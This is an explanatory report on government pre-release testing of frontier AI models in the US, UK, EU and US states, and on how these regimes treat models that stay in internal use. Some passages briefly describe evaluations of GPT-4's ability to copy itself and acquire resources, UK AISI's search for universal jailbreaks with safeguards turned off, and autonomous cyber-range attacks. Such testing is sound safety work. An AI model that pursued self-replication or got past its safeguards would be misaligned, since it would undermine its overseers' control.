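# Government testing of frontier AI models before release, and how it applies to models that are never released

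## What counts as release, and what it means to satisfy a testing requirement

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the best-known ones, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI build others. Since 2023, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China have set up ways to examine these models or learn about them from their developers. Some of these arrangements are binding law, and others are agreements that a company can decline. Many begin to apply around the time a developer releases its model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this to ordinary product regulation, which assumes that risk comes from outside use and that duties begin when a product enters the market.

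AI companies start using their models before release. Their staff may write code or run experiments with a model for months before any customer sees it, and a company may decide never to sell it. Whether such a company has met its obligations, or has any, depends on the trigger, the event that brings a legal duty or a request into effect. The trigger can be training, internal use, a first outside customer or a public launch.

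The word "deploy" often causes confusion. Researchers use "internal deployment" to mean that a company uses a model for real work without giving it to outsiders. Kwon and Casper report that California and New York define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes purely internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed texts from the United States and the EU and found that in most of them, "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly mentioned internal use. Courts may read the texts more narrowly, however.

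### The stages of access

A developer first trains a model to predict text, using a very large dataset, then adjusts it with further data so that it follows instructions and declines harmful requests. During training, only the people building the model handle it.

Internal deployment starts when the model does real work inside the company. Stix, Pistillo and their colleagues define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper add that the system must be performing tasks and generating value, which separates internal deployment from development. The company may not notice when internal deployment begins. For example, an engineer tries a new model on a bug, a team adopts it, and some weeks later the company depends on it. Staff may also work with a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a public model refuse dangerous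 requests. Users, researchers and journalists regularly produce information about a public model, but a regulator knows little about an internal one beyond what the company chooses to disclose.

The developer may give government testers access to the model. The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their examination of a model's capabilities and safeguards before release is usually called pre-deployment evaluation. Testers can receive a model before the company's own staff rely on it, or long afterwards.

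In a limited release, a developer gives the model to selected outside organisations but not to the public. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 this way on 26 June 2026, with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the US government. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the news outlet Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

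Public release makes a model available to anyone who signs up, pays or downloads it. If the model runs on servers the company controls, the company can still alter or withdraw it. It loses that ability once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone with enough hardware can then run and modify a copy. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) writes that developers lose control at this point. If a test finds a problem after the weights are published, the company cannot recall the model.

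A model can stop at any of these stages. Meta used the code-generating tool TestGen-LLM only internally, for its Instagram and Facebook platforms. Versions of one model can also stop at different stages. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5.

GPT-4 is the usual example of a long gap between finishing a model and releasing it publicly. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) dates the end of training to August 2022, and the company launched the model in March 2023. In between, it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision. It recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe the model and gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a private research group, which tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. ARC found it ineffective at this. No government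 testing body took part, because neither CAISI's predecessor nor UK AISI existed yet.

Stix's group and Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, both cite this as six months of internal availability. It is good evidence that a frontier model can exist for half a year out of public view, but weaker evidence of internal deployment in the strict sense. OpenAI describes testing and repairing GPT-4 during those months and does not say how much staff used it for everyday work.

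The episode also shows that test results for one version of a model may not hold for another. ARC never had the final model and could not fine-tune the versions it did have. The final version was better at some of the relevant skills, and OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need further experiments on that version.

### Information, a test, a waiting period, permission

Commentators often run together four things that a government may want from a developer.

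The lightest requirement is to provide information. The developer tells officials or the public something it knows, and no official needs access to the model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, works mainly this way. Under the law, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it, companies choose their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also asked for information. It required frontier developers to share their safety test results with the federal government, according to Loesel's *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026). The companies ran those tests themselves.

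In a government test, officials run the model. CAISI does so under voluntary agreements with developers. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adds a classified process for measuring how capable a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, sets the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model".

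Under a waiting period, a developer is required or asked to hold a model back for a set time. Executive Order 14409 provides for the government to have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to other "trusted partners", organisations chosen for early access. A pure waiting period ends when the set time is up, whatever anyone has found. It can also serve only as notice, without any test.

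Permission is the strictest requirement, because the developer may not go ahead until an authority agrees. Under Executive Order 14409, nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* says this clause rules out an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that must approve a medicine before its sale, even though the order sets up the benchmark that such a regime would need. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill now before Congress, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

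A government can also block a model without having tested it under any agreed procedure. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that after this episode the voluntary framework became a licensing system in practice. Its best evidence is that OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, limited it at the government's request, and released the model more widely only after the government reportedly approved. OpenAI's decision to wait does not establish a legal duty to ask, but it came two weeks after a competitor had lost its public product, and a company in that position has little reason to find out whether it could have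 refused.

A developer can give officials information about an unreleased model, or let them test it, at any time, but a waiting period or a permission requirement always applies to some next step. If that step is release, neither requirement affects a developer that intends to keep the model inside the company. They would affect that developer only if a law applied them to training or internal use.

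### Three senses of "satisfy"

Three hypothetical companies illustrate the three possible answers to whether a developer can satisfy a testing requirement without releasing the model.

Larkfield trains a frontier model and uses it only to speed up its own research. Under the California and New York laws, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model, and deploying means giving a third party access. No third party has access to Larkfield's model, so Larkfield owes no report. Because the reporting duty never arose, it would be wrong to say that Larkfield has complied with it, and the public has no report to read. Larkfield would have to publish one before giving its first outside customer access to the model.

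Kwon and Casper find a similar gap in a federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a model left the developer's custody. Another clause would require developers to provide code, training data and weights on request, but officials would first have to know whom to ask, and a company could run a powerful internal system for years without their noticing.

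Marrable also keeps its model to itself, and relies on it for most of its programming. The company is large enough to count as a "large frontier developer" in California, so it must assess the catastrophic risks of its internal use and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. Marrable does the assessment and files the summaries on time, so it has fully met this duty without releasing the model. Because Larkfield and Marrable can fall under the same statute, the answer has to be worked out for each duty separately, rather than for each law as a whole.

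Analysts disagree about how much Marrable's compliance is worth. GovAI describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. Kwon and Casper object that the state receives summaries without the underlying data, and they find no independent way to check those summaries in the law's text. If they are right, Marrable can satisfy the requirement by submitting its own unverified account.

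Osier takes an unreleased model to the federal government under Executive Order 14409. Officials run the classified benchmark and determine that the model is a covered frontier model. This designation opens the next steps in the order, which are government access for up to 30 days and a joint choice of trusted partners. It is not a pass or a fail, and a result below the threshold would not have been a pass either, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. Osier can still keep the model unreleased. The order did not require Osier to submit the model, so Osier has not satisfied a requirement by doing so.

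That reading rests on the order alone, because the framework that implements it is still secret. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House called the framework final on 3 August without disclosing the document, the testing metrics or a start date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in the autumn the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says even the range of models the framework covers is unknown. The framework may contain something closer to a pass mark than the order does.

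### The regimes from 2023 to December 2026

- **2023:** China issues its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden issues Executive Order 14110.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, and the British and American governments announce their testing institutes.
- **13 June 2024:** The EU adopts its AI Act.
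- **2024:** Anthropic and OpenAI agree to voluntary testing by the US institute, now CAISI.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- **2 August 2025:** The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models take effect, three weeks after the EU publishes a Code of Practice for them.
- **29 September 2025:** California's SB 53 becomes law.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor signs the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.
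- **May 2026:** More developers join CAISI's voluntary testing.
- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.
- **26 June 2026:** OpenAI begins its limited release of GPT-5.6, to organisations vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).
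- **3 August 2026:** The White House declares its voluntary testing framework final.
- **October 2026:** Illinois now has a frontier AI law alongside California and New York, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).
- **Early December 2026:** Three frontier AI bills are before Congress or in draft, and a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.
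- **6 December 2026:** Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejects a law requiring independent tests, warning that it could cost the country access to foreign models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

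## Pre-deployment evaluation: what American and British government testers ask for

CAISI and UK AISI test models that developers submit voluntarily. No law requires submission, and neither body can forbid a release. A developer can therefore have a model tested and never release it, or not submit it at all. In practice, the situation became more complicated in 2026, when the White House began asking developers to limit who received their new models. For a few weeks, the British testers were among those left out.

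### The agreements

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Its first agreements date from 29 August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. They were with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, which Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes as not legally binding. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the American National Standards Institute's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks.

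Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. The technology news site The Next Web attributed the expansion to Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

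None of this requires a company to submit a model it doesn't plan to release. The 2024 wording ties access to public release, so a company could read it as excluding such a model. NIST's broader 2026 description covers evaluating models before they are publicly available, which could include a model that is used internally and never released. But NIST describes what the agreements make possible and mentions no obligation to hand anything over.

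The question matters less than it might because companies can withdraw from the agreements. The Next Web reported that a signatory can do so at any time, and that a company that finds dangerous capabilities in its model could legally refuse to submit it and release it anyway. Since companies can legally release untested models, Larkfield, the hypothetical company that uses its model only for its own research, could sign a similar agreement and never submit its model without breaking the law.

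Companies still have political reasons to take part. According to The Next Web, developers cooperate partly to head off legislation that would make testing compulsory, and the administration's dislike of regulation weakened that threat. That was a fair reading in May. In June the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models, which showed that the government could act against a developer without new legislation.

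### How a test runs

The developer usually gives testers a different version of the model from the one customers will get. If the public version refuses to help a tester with a weapon, the tester learns something about the safeguards but very little about the model's underlying knowledge. NIST reports that developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

CAISI uses these versions to look for capabilities that bear on national security. The Next Web lists routes to making biological weapons, the automation of cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour that would be hard to control at scale. UK AISI itself gives a similar list: cyber risks, chemical and biological misuse, and autonomous capabilities. It also examines how well safeguards work, which requires having them switched on.

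OpenAI has described how UK AISI tested its safeguards against biological misuse. The testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get past a model's safeguards on a range of forbidden requests. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguard systems, "helpful-only" models, and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. It also let them read the chain of thought (the written intermediate reasoning) of the internal models that monitor conversations for danger, and it turned off some protections during the test so that they could probe the others separately.

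No customer has this kind of access, and OpenAI had to do custom work to provide it. Even a government with a legal right to demand a copy of a model would need the developer's help to run a test this thorough. Voluntary agreements have an advantage here because a company that chose to take part has less reason to do only the minimum.

Some testing takes place in classified settings, as the US agreements allow. This presumably lets officials use test material that they could not show to a company. This testing is separate from the classified cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409, although CAISI also has a part in the administration's wider testing framework.

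The results go first to the government and the developer. Evaluators from other agencies may join a test and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from across the government. NIST writes that the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements". The developer therefore decides whether to fix any serious weakness the testers find.

The public now learns little from the American tests. CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In August, members of Congress began asking why. For a model that is never released, the developer's account may now be the only one that people outside government see.

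### Two published evaluations

In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before the company released it on 5 December. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. The last of these bears most directly on internal deployment, because a developer has reason to do its own research with a model that is good at AI development.

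UK AISI used agent-based tests for software and AI development. In these tests, the model gets a task and tools, such as the ability to run code, and works in steps, seeing the result of each action before choosing the next. This is closer to real use than a list of questions, but it takes longer to set up and run, and time was short. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* says the testing took place during "a limited period of pre-deployment access".

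Short access matters because a capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. When a model fails a task, the testers may not have found the right tools or instructions in the time they had. The institutes also specified that they had tested "a version of" o1. ARC had the same difficulty with GPT-4 in 2022, when it never received the final model. A developer that uses a model internally for months could in principle give testers much longer, since no launch date would be approaching, but it isn't required to.

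UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) covers those two OpenAI models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers used a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt an attack without harming anyone. Designers often plant weaknesses in such ranges for the attacker to find, but UK AISI planted none in its new range, called Zero Energy. It built the range as a company network, modelled the likely threats to it and reviewed the security of its design, then tested whether a model working alone could find and exploit a way in.

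GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the range, which UK AISI calls its hardest to date. The testers note that they had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the test does not measure what a member of the public could do with the released versions.

A company's own staff may work with a helpful-only version of a model. A test with the safeguards off is probably the better guide to that internal use, even though it is less informative about the public product.

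### More than 40 evaluations

NIST said that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, "including on state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased". Developers had handed over these models for testing, which is the clearest evidence available that a government can test a model that has not been released and is not even close to release.

The figure is weaker evidence about models that companies do not plan to release. A model that was unreleased on the day of the announcement might have been due to launch the following week, abandoned after the test, or in daily use at the company. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had then given only to selected partners, would also count as unreleased. NIST named none of the models and did not say how many of the evaluations involved unreleased ones. The total may include tests of models that were already public, because NIST says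 the agreements also cover assessment after release.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many frontier models were in internal use over the same period without CAISI seeing them. The forty evaluations could cover nearly all of the models that mattered or only a small part of them. CAISI has no way to find out under the voluntary system, because it can't compel companies to hand over documents or disclose what they have built.

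CAISI's resources also limit how much it could do if developers offered it more. ABC News reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. OpenAI is among those asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

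### Whether a test can end in refusal

Under the agreements, CAISI has no authority to delay or block a release, and it cannot seek a court order against a developer, The Next Web reported in May. A company can release its model whatever the test results are.

Other parts of the government have nevertheless influenced what happens after officials learn what a model can do. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported in June that the White House knew about GPT-5.6's capabilities before OpenAI agreed to the administration's request for a limited rollout. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. Fear of the same treatment may have influenced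 OpenAI, but it cannot fully explain the company's cooperation.

In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could have the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Both statements appear in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of CNBC's report. They could both be accurate, because choosing a model's first recipients would give officials considerable control over its release even if they never issued an approval.

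Such a request can have much the same effect as a refusal on a company that wants to sell its model, but a company that only wants to use its model internally loses nothing. A model kept from the public by officials' objections may still be used heavily inside the company that built it.

### UK AISI's access and the American request to go first

UK AISI is a directorate of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is better funded than CAISI but has no more power to compel a developer. It describes itself as having "priority access to top models", which depends on developers' consent and on cooperation arrangements such as its research memorandum with Google DeepMind. It can test models whose weights anyone can download without that consent, but it has no comparable way to test unreleased models. It has tested two downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and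 DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their cyber capabilities were similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

The weakness of this position became visible in September 2026, when Anthropic gave its new Mythos 5.1 model to several American organisations but not to UK AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

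On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

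The sources establish that the White House made a request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, which the sources do not support. No legal order has come to light, and the official who spoke to Politico described a policy under which the US would review models first, so that it could secure its own systems before partners received the models.

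The same official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the two governments' joint test of o1 in 2024, or with UK AISI's unbroken record of testing Anthropic's models until September. The policy may have been newer than the official suggested. Alternatively, American officials may always have wanted to test first, and may have finished with earlier models soon enough for the British to test them before release.

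The administration reversed the request within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story based on reporting by the Telegraph, stated that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without displeasing the administration. The British government confirmed on 12 October that the institute would keep testing models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who had lobbied for the change, said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome was.

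His caution seems justified. The Zero Energy results show that UK AISI has since reported on OpenAI's newest models with their safeguards disabled, though publication in December does not by itself show that the testers had the models before launch. In Washington, the office that made the September request has gained influence over the American testers. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November CAISI officials had been instructed to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others expect the move to bring the centre more attention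 and perhaps more money.

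## The 30-day window in the 2026 US executive order

CAISI's agreements let each developer decide when, or whether, to submit its model for government testing. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, adds another voluntary route with a timetable. Almost everything in the order that is relevant to unreleased models is in section 3. Officials have since written a seven-page framework for carrying out that section, but they have not published it. The order answers some questions about unreleased models, and the framework may answer others.

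### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the White House order gave three cabinet members 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the system. They were the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the director of the NSA) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks). The three had to consult the commerce secretary (acting through the head of NIST) and several White House officials. The section does not mention CAISI, although CAISI had been testing frontier models for the government since 2024.

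Clause (a) requires officials to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes this decision and must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Read strictly, the clause lets the NSA director set the threshold but doesn't specify who applies it to a particular model. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, assumes that the director also designates the models, which is probably necessary if the threshold is classified. Officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company that submits a model isn't guaranteed to see how it scored.

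Clause (b) lists what developers "would be able to" do under a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government to determine whether "model(s) under development" count as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access partly so they can protect critical infrastructure.

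The offer to assess models under development does not depend on release. A company could accept it while still training a model, without having to say what it planned to do with the model afterwards. It is less certain that the offer covers finished models. Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment from development, and by their usage a model that staff already rely on is no longer under development. Officials seem unlikely to turn a developer away for this reason, since the system works only if developers come forward.

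The access in clause (b) comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These mainly protect the developer, whose model would be a valuable target for theft. "Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a one-week review would fit the text.

Clause (c) disclaims any licensing requirement for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The list omits internal use, although nothing else in the section would authorise a permit requirement for that either.

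The disclaimer limits section 3 only. Section 5 preserves any authority that other laws give a department, and ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its authority under export control law against Anthropic's models. Under section 5, the order also gives no one a right they could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it to end a review that ran past 30 days. The developer could still release the model, because the order does not require it to wait.

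Section 2 of the order directs officials to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Its examples of operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order is partly a plan for getting strong models to defenders early. A company that keeps its model in-house contributes nothing to that plan, but the order does not require it to share the model.

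### What the 30 days count back from

The window ends when the developer plans to release its model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner and gets the model before the rest. The clause does not mention public release, which usually comes later.

Two law firm articles, Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* and Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, place the 30-day window before release to trusted partners. Much of the other coverage is less exact. Axios' *AI+ Government* described access "up to 30 days before public release", and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described government previews before models reach the public. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court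 brief by a nonprofit suing to obtain the framework, refers to 30 days of "exclusive access" before release, but the order does not promise exclusivity.

The difference is harmless if partners and the public get a model on the same day. It matters when the two dates are weeks apart, or when the public never gets the model. Suppose that three companies each have a model that would count as covered:

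- **Pellworth** plans to give its model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 29 March.
- **Dunmere** plans to give its model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and has no plans for a public release.
- **Larkfield**, the company from the earlier examples that uses its model only for its own research, puts the model to work on 1 March 2027 and plans no release of any kind.

| Developer | Earliest start of the window, counting from partners (the order's text) | Earliest start, counting from public release (the common reading) |
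|---|---|---|
| Pellworth | 30 January 2027 | 27 February 2027 |
| Dunmere | 30 January 2027 | No window |
| Larkfield | No window | No window |

On the common reading, the government would get Pellworth's model only two days before the partners did. Dunmere could give a model with strong hacking abilities to dozens of companies without the timetable ever applying. This is realistic, because Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

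Larkfield has no date to count the 30 days from on either reading. It can still ask for an assessment at any time. If officials find that the model is covered, Larkfield can let them examine it for as long as both sides agree, much as developers do with CAISI. This would not count as observing the 30-day window, because no release is planned. If Larkfield decided in the summer to offer the model to partners on 1 October, the window would open on 1 September, when its staff would already have been using the model for six months.

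The order also has gaps that could affect the other two companies. It sets no date for a developer that releases a model to the public without first giving it to trusted partners. Officials would presumably count back from the public launch, but the order does not specify this. It also does not define "trusted partners", as the law firm Steptoe points out. If only organisations chosen jointly with the government qualify, Dunmere could give its model to ordinary business customers and argue that it had no window either.

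An earlier draft of the order would have set a 90-day review before release, which The Next Web calls mandatory, and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. According to The Next Web, Trump rejected the draft on 21 May and called off the signing because he feared it would weaken the American lead in AI. If the 90 days had also counted back from release to partners, Pellworth's window would have opened on 1 December 2026. The longer review might have changed nothing for Larkfield, because a review that counts back from a release has no start date without one, even if the review is mandatory. The formal evaluation authority might have applied to Larkfield, depending on how the draft defined it.

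### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline, but when the White House called the framework final on 3 August, it would not disclose who had seen it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 3 August 2026).

On 4 August officials went through the framework with a group of companies at the White House. Nolan reports that the group included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. One of her sources said only a handful of companies were in the room for the framework discussion. According to Semafor, officials told the companies that they would not publish the document but would hold a public event to promote it later that month.

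Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mostly from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that the framework does not clearly define either of the last two terms (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). This definition does not match the order, which uses a classified cyber threshold to determine which models are covered. The framework may add conditions to that threshold, or the sources may have summarised the framework loosely.

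Axios' sources also said that officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the reviews. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes sense because results for an early version may not hold for the final one, as happened with ARC's tests of GPT-4. But it also means the review comes late, and by then the company may have been using earlier versions of the model for months.

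The framework does not currently cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told industry representatives they might add them later. The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. Nolan notes that it also leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But including them might achieve little, because the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", which China does not care about, according to a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

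### Whether the framework reaches internal use

It is unknown whether the framework covers internal use. The only relevant reported detail comes from Axios, which wrote that during the 30-day review "employees would be limited from accessing models", without specifying whose employees. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, in which case a company would have to cut back its own use of a model while the government examined it. Protect Democracy's brief refers to "company employees", but it cites the same Axios story, which does not contain that phrase.

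The limit may instead apply to everyone who handles the copy under review, including government staff, to prevent leaks or theft. The developer's employees could then keep using their own copy. This reading seems at least as likely, because Axios also describes high-security storage and detailed logs of who accesses the models, and the order makes government access subject to protections against insider risk.

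Even if Nolan is right, the restriction would apply only during a review of at most 30 days, and only to a company that had submitted its model. Pellworth could use its model freely until the review began. Larkfield would probably never come under the restriction, because the review takes place before a release and Larkfield is not releasing its model.

### The lawsuit over the text

On 7 August Protect Democracy filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on public access to government records, for the text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement. It sent the requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that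 the government created under another part of the order.

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy filed suit on 1 September. Its brief argues that the order classifies only the benchmark, so the rest of the framework should be open to disclosure. A White House official had already come close to conceding the point, telling Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

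In mid-September the science office released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly all of the useful content was blacked out. The pages showed little except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the conversation.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement that month, according to The Information. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October and its index of what it was withholding. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, but nevertheless released none of them.

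One record is the framework itself, a Word document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government is withholding it partly on national security grounds, and the letter warns of "grave damage" from unauthorised disclosure. That exemption covers only properly classified information, so the claim is hard to reconcile with what the official told Axios in August. The government may have classified the document later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely.

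Another 28 records are emails, and one Commerce Department letter, in which officials told AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. Their contents are withheld, but they are probably still the most informative items in the index. The earliest dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework and one day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, so officials were clearing recipients before they had finished the rules for it. The government said it derived the names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. This suggests that companies propose recipients and officials clear them, which may be how the order's joint choice of partners works in practice.

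The last record is a draft executive order dated 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the final one. The government said it was the record covering the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. A draft is weak evidence of legal authority, though a truly voluntary arrangement may need little such authority. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding the records.

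### Criticisms, replies and proposed repairs

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects to leaving the system to the national security agencies. In a statement that Nolan quotes, she argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The concern is strongest if the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The order requires the director to consult other officials, and Axios' sources expect several offices to share the reviews. But these officials all answer to the president, and the order gives developers no way to appeal to anyone outside the administration.

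The case for a secret benchmark is stronger than the case for a secret framework. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published hacking test, and the test might help attackers. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to "hide how the program works". Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the document is still changing. The second reason is weak, because agencies can publish a document and revise it later.

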